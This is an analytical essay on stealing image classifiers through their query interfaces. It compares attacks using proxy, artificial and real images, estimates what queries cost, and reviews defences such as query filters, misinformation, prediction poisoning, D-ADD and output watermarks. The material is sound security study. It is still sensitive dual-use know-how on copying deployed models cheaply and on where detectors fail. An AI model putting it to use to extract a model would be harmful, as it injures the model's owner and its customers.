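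The experiment does support the narrower claim that an attacker without real data depends on the owner not altering the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. Such alterations affect an attacker with real images much less, because the model usually classifies those images with high confidence and returns its unaltered outputs.

Some owners may also reasonably choose to leave the victim's answers unaltered. Altering them loses some accuracy, since the victim will sometimes have low confidence in a genuine task input and give that customer a false answer. A confidence threshold can also miss many random images because the victim is overconfident on them, although softening the probabilities fixed that. Whether misinformation is a good defence for a deployed service is a separate question from whether proxy data can teach a task.

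### Is the data more important than the method?

*Attackers Can Do Better* isn't framed as a reply to Shafran and colleagues, but its experiments test their main claim. The victim in the results below is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.61% accuracy that returns only hard labels. The copy is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker queries with one of three kinds of image:

- images from CIFAR-10 itself
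- images from CINIC-10, a different and more difficult dataset for the same task
- artificial images of the task from Stable Diffusion

In the last column, the attacker uses active learning to choose among the artificial images.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Artificial, random choice | Artificial, active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 71.32% | 66.06% | 68.30% |
| 5,000 | 89.11% | 82.19% | 69.44% | 72.75% |
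| 10,000 | 92.01% | 84.83% | 73.72% | 78.51% |
| 20,000 | 93.35% | 87.32% | 76.31% | 78.91% |
| 45,000 | 95.29% | 89.43% | 77.10% | – |

Replacing artificial images with real ones raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points, while choosing the artificial images more cleverly raised it by 2 to 5. A thousand real images gave higher accuracy than 45,000 artificial ones. This supports Shafran and colleagues' claim that the data matter more than the selection method.

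The copy trained on 45,000 real images was also more accurate than the victim. An attacker with that much real data and a pretrained network needs the victim only as a labelling oracle, a source of labels for those images.

But all three kinds of image show the victim's ten classes, so the table doesn't compare real images with unrelated ones. Orekondy and colleagues made that comparison in *Knockoff Nets* and found a much smaller advantage for real images. Their copy of a bird classifier reached 70.1% accuracy when trained on adaptively chosen OpenImages photographs and 70.3% when trained on the victim's own images. For the indoor-scene classifier, the figures were 70.2% and 74.4%.

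The number of images explains part of this, since the bird attack used ten unrelated photographs for every real one. Shafran and colleagues kept the total fixed, so each proxy query replaced one that could have used a real image. That is the right comparison if queries are expensive and real images are easy to get. Most attackers, however, pay a fraction of a cent per query and can download a million photographs but not the owner's bird pictures.

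The choice of proxy dataset also matters. The SVHN house numbers in Shafran and colleagues' experiments are less varied than ImageNet. ImageNet can also work better than artificial images of the right classes, at least for CIFAR-10. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports 83.06% accuracy for an earlier attack that sent 30,000 images from outside the task and received hard labels. The paper's own attack, which used artificial images and active learning, reached 78.91% with 20,000 queries, and more queries did not help it much.

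Correia-Silva and colleagues showed that using more images can make up for drawing them from outside the task's domain. Their CIFAR-10 copy reached 90.0% with 269,000 images from the task's domain and 94.0% with 3.4 million from outside it. The larger attack sent nearly 13 times as many queries, so whether it was the better choice depends on what a query costs.

### What the queries may cost

Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with the $2,400 they say it would cost to have people label the data. (They name Google as the source of this figure, but it is the one they give for Amazon.) An attack that needs 20 million generated queries is cheaper than labeling only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while an attack with 3,000 real images is cheaper at anything below $0.80 per query.

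The table shows the same calculation for two other attacks. It also shows the total cost at $1 to $2 per thousand queries, the price Orekondy and colleagues reported for image-recognition services in 2018.

| Attack | Queries | Break-even price per query | Bill at 2018 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained during the attack | 20,000,000 | $0.00012 | $20,000–40,000 |
| Random photographs, as in *Knockoff Nets* | 60,000 | $0.04 | $60–120 |
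| Artificial images with active learning | 10,000 | $0.24 | $10–20 |
| Real images | 3,000 | $0.80 | $3–6 |

At these prices, 20 million queries cost at least eight times as much as the labels. Truong and colleagues use some of these queries to estimate how the victim would respond to a changed image, by sending it an image and a slightly changed version and comparing the answers. Sanyal and colleagues use the copy for this estimate instead. For every five batches of images that train Truong and colleagues' copy, two more go to the comparisons, so only 71% of the queries, or about 14 million, train the copy.

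The last few points also cost the most. The copy needed about 10 million queries to reach 85%, 20 million for 88.1% and 30 million for 89.9%. At $1 per thousand queries, the final 1.8 points cost $10,000.

An attack with ordinary proxy images avoids this problem, since 60,000 queries cost far less than $2,400. But that comparison is too generous to the attacker, because nobody would label a whole dataset to get a model as bad as some of the copies. A fairer calculation asks how many real images would give the same accuracy. Suppose they number n, and each costs a to collect and l to label. Ignoring the cost of training, an attack with Q queries saves money if the price of a query is below

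n(a + l) / Q

At $2,400 for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, each label costs 4.8 cents. Suppose for now that collecting the images is free and that the attacker queries the classifier once with each of 50,000 proxy images, for a total of $50 to $100.

- *CIFAR-100 as the proxy.* The copy's accuracy of 93.5% is higher than the 92.1% from 25,000 real images. Labelling that many would cost $1,200, so the attack saves at least $1,100.
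- *House numbers as the proxy.* The copy's accuracy is 66.6%. A pretrained copy reached 82.31% with only 1,000 real images, which would cost $48 to label. The attack costs more and gives a worse model.

The same price per query can therefore make one proxy dataset a bargain and another a waste of money. (The number of queries behind the two accuracies may have been higher than 50,000, which would make both attacks more expensive.)

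Pretrained networks have shifted this comparison in favour of real data. The copy in Shafran and colleagues' experiment needed 5,000 real images to reach 79.2%, while the pretrained ResNet-18 did better with 1,000. Proxy attacks also benefit from pretraining, but they save the attacker only a small labelling project when that would have been enough.

### Where labels or images are expensive

Pictures of the things in CIFAR-10, such as frogs and trucks, are easy to find, and almost anyone can label them. Other tasks have a higher n, a or l.

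At 4.8 cents each, labels for the bird victim's 6,000 photographs would cost $288, and the attack would cost $60 to $120. The saving is small, but few people can tell 200 species apart, so the labels would probably cost much more. If a doctor charged $1 to grade each photograph, the 34,000 labels for the eye-disease victim would cost $34,000, plus the cost of obtaining photographs of patients' retinas. The attack would still cost no more than $120.

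However, the eye-disease copy was also one of the worst. The savings on labels and images are largest for specialised tasks, but a public proxy dataset is least likely to work well for those tasks. This is only slightly reassuring for the owner of a medical classifier, since an attacker may accept a mediocre model for $120 if the alternative costs $34,000.

### Costs besides queries

The price of the queries leaves out some of the attacker's expenses. Truong and colleagues note that the results can be sensitive to the training settings, but their query budgets don't include the queries used to tune the attack. Computing time also costs money. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial services that turn text into embeddings. Copying one service cost under $300, with about $88 paid for its outputs and $198 for the computing to train the larger version of the copy.

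Training a model on real data also takes computing time, so computing time doesn't necessarily favour either approach. Real data does make the result easier to check. An attacker with no labelled task data can't measure the copy's accuracy on the real task, and its accuracy on their own proxy images can be very misleading. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a copy trained on 45,000 artificial images was right on 95.08% of held-out artificial images but only 77.10% of real ones. A copy trained on CINIC-10 scored lower on held-out CINIC-10 images (71.02%) than on the real test (89.43%).

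An attacker can cheaply estimate the copy's accuracy with a few hundred real images. Labeling 500 images at 4.8 cents each costs $24, and if the copy is about 80% accurate, the estimate will usually be within 3.5 points of the true value. The attacker could also collect another 500 for training, which is 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. Shafran and colleagues found that proxy queries helped most at that share. The cheapest attack on an everyday task may well combine a few hundred real images with many thousands of public ones.

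### What real data can't replace

All these comparisons assume that the attacker wants an accurate model. An attacker who copies the victim in order to attack it wants to know which mistakes the victim makes. Human labels for real images don't contain that information, however cheap they are, so this attacker has to query the victim.

Even then, the victim's mistakes are hard to copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* measured how often a copy trained on 45,000 real images agreed with its victim, separately for test images the victim classified correctly and incorrectly. Each copy had the same architecture as its victim.

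| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Agreement where the victim is right | Agreement where the victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, trained from scratch | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

The ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images, and its copy, which was pretrained, repeated only about 135 of these mistakes. In the other two rows, the copy and the victim started the same way, and the copy repeated about twice as large a share of the victim's mistakes. The paper suggests that the matching start explains the difference.

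An attacker looking for the victim's errors would therefore still miss many of them, even with plenty of real data. These copies were trained on hard labels, and soft labels might have revealed more of the errors. The price comparison also doesn't apply here, because the attacker can't buy the victim's errors from anyone else.

### Attacking a commercial service

Orekondy and colleagues' attack on a face-analysis service is a useful check on these estimates because they paid real prices to copy a model they hadn't trained. For about $30 of queries, they made copies with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy.

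The test labels were the service's own answers, so the score roughly measures fidelity, though screening the answers by hand may have removed some of the service's mistakes. Agreement on about four out of five answers is a decent result for $30, but a customer who needed reliable answers would notice the difference between the copy and the service.

Every query was a picture of a face, so the attacker already had task images, though from a different source. This experiment is therefore closer to CINIC-10 than to sending photographs of trucks to a bird classifier, and it fits Shafran and colleagues' description of a labelling oracle quite well. At 4.8 cents each, 30,000 labels would have cost $1,440, even if labelling all the attributes of a face cost no more than labelling one CIFAR-10 image. An attack can therefore be very profitable even when it saves nothing on data collection.

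The 2018 price is only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay today, and the form of the output matters as much as the price. Truong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most services returned a probability for every class. If a service returns only the top label, the same queries can produce a much less accurate copy. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an earlier attack that queried a CIFAR-10 victim with 100,000 images from outside the task. The copy reached 88.20% accuracy with probabilities and 53.60% with only the top labels. At $1 to $2 per thousand queries, either version would cost $100 to $200. That is a reasonable price for the copy made from probabilities, but the copy made from top labels is worse than a model trained on 1,000 real images.

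The distillation campaigns reported in 2026 collected text generated by language models, so they are not evidence about copying a classifier from its probabilities.

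## Defences against queries from proxy data

The owner of a classifier can try to recognise an attacker's queries and refuse them, return answers that make poor training data, or prepare evidence that someone else's model is a copy. Queries drawn from proxy data differ from the classifier's training data, and most of the defences in this section depend on detecting that difference.

### Recognising proxy queries

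In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Buse Gul Atli and colleagues repeated the attack from *Knockoff Nets* with 100,000 ImageNet images, then built a filter to place in front of the victim. The filter is a classifier trained to separate the victim's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet images, which serve as examples of what an attacker might send. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed and trained only a new last layer. Once the owner has computed the features, this training takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

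The test used the victim's test images to represent honest queries. The attack queries were either 10,000 other ImageNet images or 20,000 images from OpenImages, which was not used to train the filter.

| Victim | Relative accuracy of the copy without a filter | ImageNet queries caught | OpenImages queries caught | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 0.75 | 99% | 99% | 1% |
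| Traffic signs | 0.97 | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 96% | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 0.91 | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects | 0.97 | 63% | 61% | 41–44% |

The filter is nearly useless for the object classifier, because ImageNet and OpenImages are full of everyday objects. It works much better for specialised tasks. Traffic signs are the most encouraging case for a classifier's owner, since the proxy images produced a very good copy of the classifier but were still easy to recognise.

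A simpler filter needs no training and flags any query for which the victim's highest probability is low. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 48% of the ImageNet queries to the bird victim and 1% of those to the eye-disease victim. The eye-disease victim classified only 71.1% of its own test images correctly, so its highest probability is probably often low for real retinal images too. A threshold that accepts almost all of those images would then have to be very low.

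The trained filter judges each query by itself, so an attacker gains nothing by using several accounts. Its main limit is that it only works when the attacker's queries look different from other customers' queries. Atli and colleagues conclude that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled images from the victim's own distribution is "virtually undetectable", and they consider this a limit of every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. Charging in advance for large numbers of queries, or restricting how fast customers can send them, would slow such an attacker but also inconvenience honest users.

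### Withholding the probabilities

The owner can also return only the top class, which withholds more than rounding the vector or returning its largest entries. Atli and colleagues compared full vectors with top-class answers on the same five victims. These copies come from a different test than those in the table above, and most are less accurate even with full vectors.

| Victim | Classes | Copy accuracy, full vector | Copy accuracy, top class only |
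|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They attribute the large losses to the number of classes and describe the loss for the other three victims as low or zero, but their table shows a loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-10. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, found a loss of only 0.2% on CIFAR-10 but 23.4% on birds, so the benefit for a ten-class victim seems to depend heavily on how the attacker trains the copy.

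Hiding or altering the probabilities while keeping the predicted label does not affect honest users who only need the label, but it deprives a doctor of important information if they want to know whether the classifier's confidence was 55% or 99%.

### Judging a batch of queries

A single unusual photograph is weak evidence against a customer, so some detectors look at many queries together. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, measure how far each query's features lie from those of typical training images. For every class, the owner chooses K training images that the victim classifies with high confidence, called anchors. When a query x arrives and the victim assigns it to a class, the owner computes

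Iⱼˡ = ‖Fˡ(x) − Fˡ(aⱼ)‖

where aⱼ is the j-th anchor of that class, Fˡ gives the victim's features at layer l, and ‖…‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. With 100 anchors and five layers, as for CIFAR-10, each query has 500 distances. A small network classifies the 500 numbers as normal or suspicious, and the owner raises an alarm if the share of suspicious queries in a batch exceeds a threshold.

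The table gives the results against *Knockoff Nets* queries:

| Victim | Proxy dataset | Attacks caught, batches of 50 | Attacks caught, batches of 500 | False alarms, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 80.3% | 90% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs | TSRD | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | LFW | 83.9% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Skin cancer | BCN20000 | 88.7% | 100% | 0% |

There were no false alarms with batches of 500. PRADA, an older detector designed for queries made by perturbing seed images, caught at most 28% of the same attacks.

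All four proxy datasets contain the same kind of subject as the victim's task, so the attack queries are harder to detect than pictures of trucks sent to a bird classifier. But the test is too easy in another way, because for three of the four victims, the small network was trained on examples of suspicious queries from the same dataset as the attack, though from different images. Only the face classifier's detector was tested on a proxy dataset it had not been trained on, and it still caught most attacks.

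Yao and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the detector works and adapt their queries to it. Detection stayed above 99% for traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 it fell to 51.3% or 32.1%, depending on the attacker's tools. They call the decrease slight, which is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 results.

To catch an attacker who uses several accounts, the paper compares customers' distances and treats two customers as partners if their distances are similar enough. In a test with 100 customers, 2 to 20 of whom worked together, the accuracy was over 91%. It isn't clear which pairs this figure covers. If it covers all 4,950, a detector that never reported anyone would have been right at least 96% of the time, because at most 190 pairs were working together.

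### Switching to false answers

If the owner refuses a query, the attacker learns that the attack has been noticed. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) instead proposes answering suspicious queries with false probabilities. Shafran and colleagues later used a similar idea to alter their victim model.

The owner trains a second network, the misinformation model, on the victim's task, but with a loss that rewards it for giving the correct class a low probability. If v(x) is the victim's probability vector and m(x) the misinformation model's, the service returns

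y′ = (1 − α) · v(x) + α · m(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here y_max is the victim's highest probability, τ is a threshold, and ν controls how sharply the answer changes around τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000.

Suppose τ is 0.70, the victim's vector for some image is (0.699, 0.201, 0.100), and the misinformation model's is (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). The victim's confidence is 0.001 below the threshold, so α = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and the attacker receives about (0.22, 0.16, 0.61). The top class changes from the first to the third. If the victim's confidence were 0.69, α would be 0.99995, and at 0.71 it would be 0.00005. Because ν is so large, hardly any real query gets a noticeable blend of the two vectors.

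The switch works only if the victim's predictions on proxy images have low confidence, but ordinary classifiers are often overconfident on them. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore use *outlier exposure*, in which the owner also trains the victim to give every class equal probability on a set of unrelated images. This probably protects the victim a little even without the second network, because an attacker can learn nothing from equal probabilities.

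The defence was tested against 50,000 proxy queries, with a copy that had the victim's architecture. According to the abstract, it lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and the victim's accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. The victim lost more accuracy in the most striking result, which was for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. The copy's accuracy fell to 14.3%, but at that setting the victim's own accuracy was about 91%, compared with 98.2% as trained. *Black-Box Dissector* also tested the defence on CIFAR-10, where the victim lost several points of accuracy at the strictest setting.

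Honest users who send clear, typical images are unaffected, except that their queries can take up to twice as much computation. Those whose images the victim classifies with low confidence receive answers designed to be wrong, and they aren't told. The paper argues that attackers who adapt to the defence would need many more queries, but it doesn't test any such attacks.

### Misdirecting the copy's training

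In *Prediction Poisoning*, the classifier's owner slightly alters every answer, so they don't need to decide who is an attacker. The changes matter little to a person reading the answer but interfere with training a copy.

The gradient that a copy follows depends on the probability vector it trains on. For a true vector y, the update direction is u = Gᵀy, where row k of G says how the copy's weights would have to change to make class k more likely. An altered vector ỹ produces a different direction, a = Gᵀỹ. The owner chooses ỹ to make the angle between the two as large as possible:

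maximise ‖ a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖ ‖², subject to Σₖ |yₖ − ỹₖ| ≤ ε

The limit ε is the most distortion the owner will accept. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 2 (all the probability may move to other classes).

To find ỹ, the owner tries the K vectors that put all the probability on a single class, picks the one that turns the direction furthest, and mixes in as much of it as ε allows. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) points out that this search is heuristic and proposes a related objective with a provably optimal solution.

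In the example from the section on training, the victim's vector was (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the half-trained copy returned (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the gradient on the logits was (−0.20, +0.10, +0.10), so training raised the first logit and lowered the others. If ε is 0.5 and only these three logits are considered, mixing in the second class's vector, (0, 1, 0), turns the gradient furthest. A 31% share of it gives an altered vector of about (0.48, 0.45, 0.07), and the copy's gradient becomes (+0.02, −0.15, +0.13). Training now raises the second logit and slightly lowers the first. The new direction is at about 97° to the old one, so a step in it makes no progress towards the victim's real answer.

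Customers who read only the top class still get the right one, but the probabilities wrongly show a near tie for an image where the victim model gave the first class a clearly higher probability.

The owner can't compute G exactly, because it depends on the attacker's copy. Orekondy and colleagues substituted a network of their own and got the best results from one with fixed random weights. The gradient also turns less in a full-sized network than in the example. On CIFAR-10, when the owner knew the attacker's weights, settings that kept the victim within 10% of its original accuracy turned the gradient by 24.9° on average. Training a copy is then slower, but the updates still point in roughly the right direction.

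Against *Knockoff Nets* with 50,000 queries, the defence lowered the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the victim lost less than one point of accuracy. For a bird classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's fell by 2 points. An accuracy of 41.9% on 200 species is poor, but the attacker has still copied much of the victim's ability.

A version of the defence that never changes the top class gave almost no protection against an attacker who ignores the probabilities. The full version gave more protection, and still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points against the most effective countermeasure that Orekondy and colleagues tried.

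Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the remaining leak to the similarity between the altered answers and the true ones. Even when they increased the distortion until the victim's top class was always wrong, copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still right about half the time. On flowers, with the victim at about 91% accuracy, the copy reached 63.6% under prediction poisoning and 14.3% under adaptive misinformation. Prediction poisoning also needs far more computation per query. But it doesn't depend on the victim having low confidence on proxy images, and at moderate settings it doesn't give any honest user a wholly invented answer.

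### Random answers for suspicious accounts

*D-ADD* (2025) combines detection with false answers. The owner summarises the features of each class's training images by their mean and covariance, and keeps a short record of the latest 16 or 32 queries from each account. The service groups an account's recent queries by predicted class and compares each group with the training images of that class:

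d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the class's training features, μ′ and Σ′ are those of the recent queries, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The distance d is zero when the two groups have the same mean and covariance. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class. If the score is above a threshold, the account gets a random label or a random vector.

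Measuring the spread of features across several queries helps detect proxy images that seem normal individually. A few CIFAR-100 photographs may each lie close to some CIFAR-10 class, but the features of sixteen such photographs are distributed differently from those of sixteen real CIFAR-10 images.

The paper compares the defence with adaptive misinformation against proxy queries that get soft labels:

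| Victim | Proxy dataset | Copy, no defence | Copy, adaptive misinformation | Copy, D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Fashion-MNIST | 97.23% | 83.5% | 10.18% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | MNIST | 48.67% | 27.5% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.11% | 77.2% | 12.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.31% | 51.0% | 3.15% |
| Flowers | Indoor-67 | 82.35% | 27.2% | 6.88% |

Copies of classifiers defended with D-ADD do little better than guessing. Adaptive misinformation protects poorly on both CIFAR tasks, where the proxy images closely resemble the task's own images. One copy made despite this defence is slightly more accurate than the copy of the undefended classifier, though differences in training could easily explain such a small gap.

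The defence lowered the victim's accuracy only slightly when honest users sent images from the victim's own test set. The text gives a loss of less than 0.1%, but the results show 0.28 points for digits and 0.37 for CIFAR-100. In a separate test of the detector alone, honest users of the CIFAR-10 classifier sent photographs from STL-10, a different dataset with mostly the same classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, the detector let through 5.7% of attack queries, compared with 0.03% when honest users sent CIFAR-10 images. The other 5% of honest queries would have received random answers.

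*D-ADD* also tests attackers who query with some real task images as well as proxy images. With 5,000 real images for the CIFAR-10 victim, a copy trained on both sets reached 89.44% accuracy without the defence and 27.46% with it. A copy trained only on the 5,000 real images reached 70.48%. Under the defence, adding the proxy images therefore made the copy less accurate than using the real images alone, which were still enough for a usable copy.

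The paper admits that an attacker with many accounts remains a problem. It estimates that escaping detection would take thousands of accounts, assuming an attack like *Knockoff Nets* needs 6 million queries. But the paper's own *Knockoff Nets* attacks used at most 60,000 queries, so an attacker with proxy data would probably need far fewer accounts.

Such tests by a defence's inventors are useful, but the inventors have an obvious interest in the result. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) found no comprehensive comparison of defences. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares defences across six attacks and also tests them against attackers who process the protected answers before training on them. It covers language models that return only text, so its results don't show whether adaptive misinformation or D-ADD would protect an image classifier.

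### Proving that a model is a copy

If an attack succeeds, the owner may still want to show that a competitor's model is a copy. One way is to use a *watermark*, an unusual behaviour that an independent model would be very unlikely to share. Traditionally, the owner trains the original model to give particular wrong answers to a secret set of inputs and later tests the suspected copy on those inputs.

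A watermark that relies on the model's answers to secret inputs works well when a thief takes the victim's actual parameters. But a copy trained on proxy data learns only from the answers to the attacker's own queries, which probably don't include the secret inputs. *How to Steer Your Adversary* makes the same point about models stolen through an interface, and concludes that they need a different kind of watermark.

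DAWN, a method from 2021, puts the watermark in the answers. The service returns false labels for a few of each customer's queries and keeps a record of them. This works whether the queries show birds or trucks, because the attacker trains on all of them. Suppose the owner of the bird classifier falsifies 100 of the 50,000 answers sent to an attacker, and the suspect model later repeats 40 of the false labels. With 200 species, an independent model would match a random label about once in 200 tries, so we would expect it to repeat none or one.

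Evidence of this kind should therefore survive when the copy has trained only on proxy data, and Atli and colleagues report that DAWN works on copies made with *Knockoff Nets*. DAWN's inventors are among the paper's authors, so this isn't an independent check. The owner must also be able to query the suspect model, so the method doesn't work on a copy that the thief uses privately. Honest customers get false labels at the same rate as attackers, 0.2% in this example, and Atli and colleagues say this may be unacceptable for uses such as malware detection.

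A thief may try to remove a watermark by processing the model's answers, but this may also remove information needed to train the copy. The 2026 benchmark for language models therefore measures the copy's ability and fidelity as well as the strength of the watermark.

*Dataset inference* looks for signs that a suspect model was copied from the victim, and it requires no false answers. A model usually behaves a little differently, perhaps more confidently, on examples it trained on than on new ones of the same kind. The owner compares the suspect's behaviour on the victim's private training images with its behaviour on similar images that the victim never trained on. A consistent difference over many images suggests that the suspect's knowledge comes from the private ones. Yao and colleagues list the technique among the ways to verify ownership after a theft.

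It is less clear that this evidence would survive in a copy made from proxy data. The copy has never trained on the private images, so any trace of them has to reach it through the victim's outputs for other images. The copy evidently learns to recognise sparrows in general this way. The victim's extra confidence about one particular photograph of a sparrow is a much finer detail, and *Attackers Can Do Better* found that copies reproduce even the victim's mistakes poorly. Many weak traces can still add up to a clear statistical result, but an owner who expects this kind of attack has better reason to rely on a watermark in the outputs.

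### False alarms and missed attacks

Honest customers also send unusual images. A birdwatcher's photograph may be blurred or taken at night, or show a species that the victim wasn't trained to recognise. Any detector has to set a threshold between these images and an attacker's, and because attacks are rare, even a good detector flags more honest customers than attackers.

Suppose the bird classifier receives a million queries, of which 1% come from an attacker. The filter from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* catches 93% of attack queries and flags 7% of honest ones:

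| | Attack | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,300 | 69,300 |

Only 12% of the 78,600 flagged queries come from the attacker. If the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 1%, as with the eye-disease filter, the attacker's share of flagged queries would be exactly half.

The harm from flagging a legitimate customer's query depends on how the owner responds. Asking the customer for a better photograph is a minor nuisance. Returning a random species is worse, and returning a random stage of eye disease could harm a patient. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, likewise find that protection and performance are especially difficult to balance where the stakes are high.

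False alarms tend to cluster in particular accounts, which makes it less useful to judge accounts instead of single queries. Someone with a bad camera sends bad photographs all the time, so the whole account looks suspicious. If false alarms were scattered at random, an honest customer would have three or four flagged queries in a batch of 50 and an attacker would have 46 or 47, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Tests in which honest users send the victim's own test images leave out customers like the one with the bad camera.

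Queries that the filter misses can still help the attacker. If the attacker sends 60,000 images and the filter misses 7%, they still receive 4,200 genuine answers. Raj and Varma copied a CIFAR-10 classifier well with about that many, although classifying birds is harder. The ImageNet pictures that get past a bird filter are also likely to show birds, and these may well be the most useful to the attacker.

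Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For the bird victim, the simple filter based on confidence caught 48% of ImageNet queries when it accepted 93% of honest ones, and 39% when it accepted 95%. In the example with a million queries, the more lenient setting would spare honest customers 19,800 false alarms and give the attacker another 900 genuine answers.
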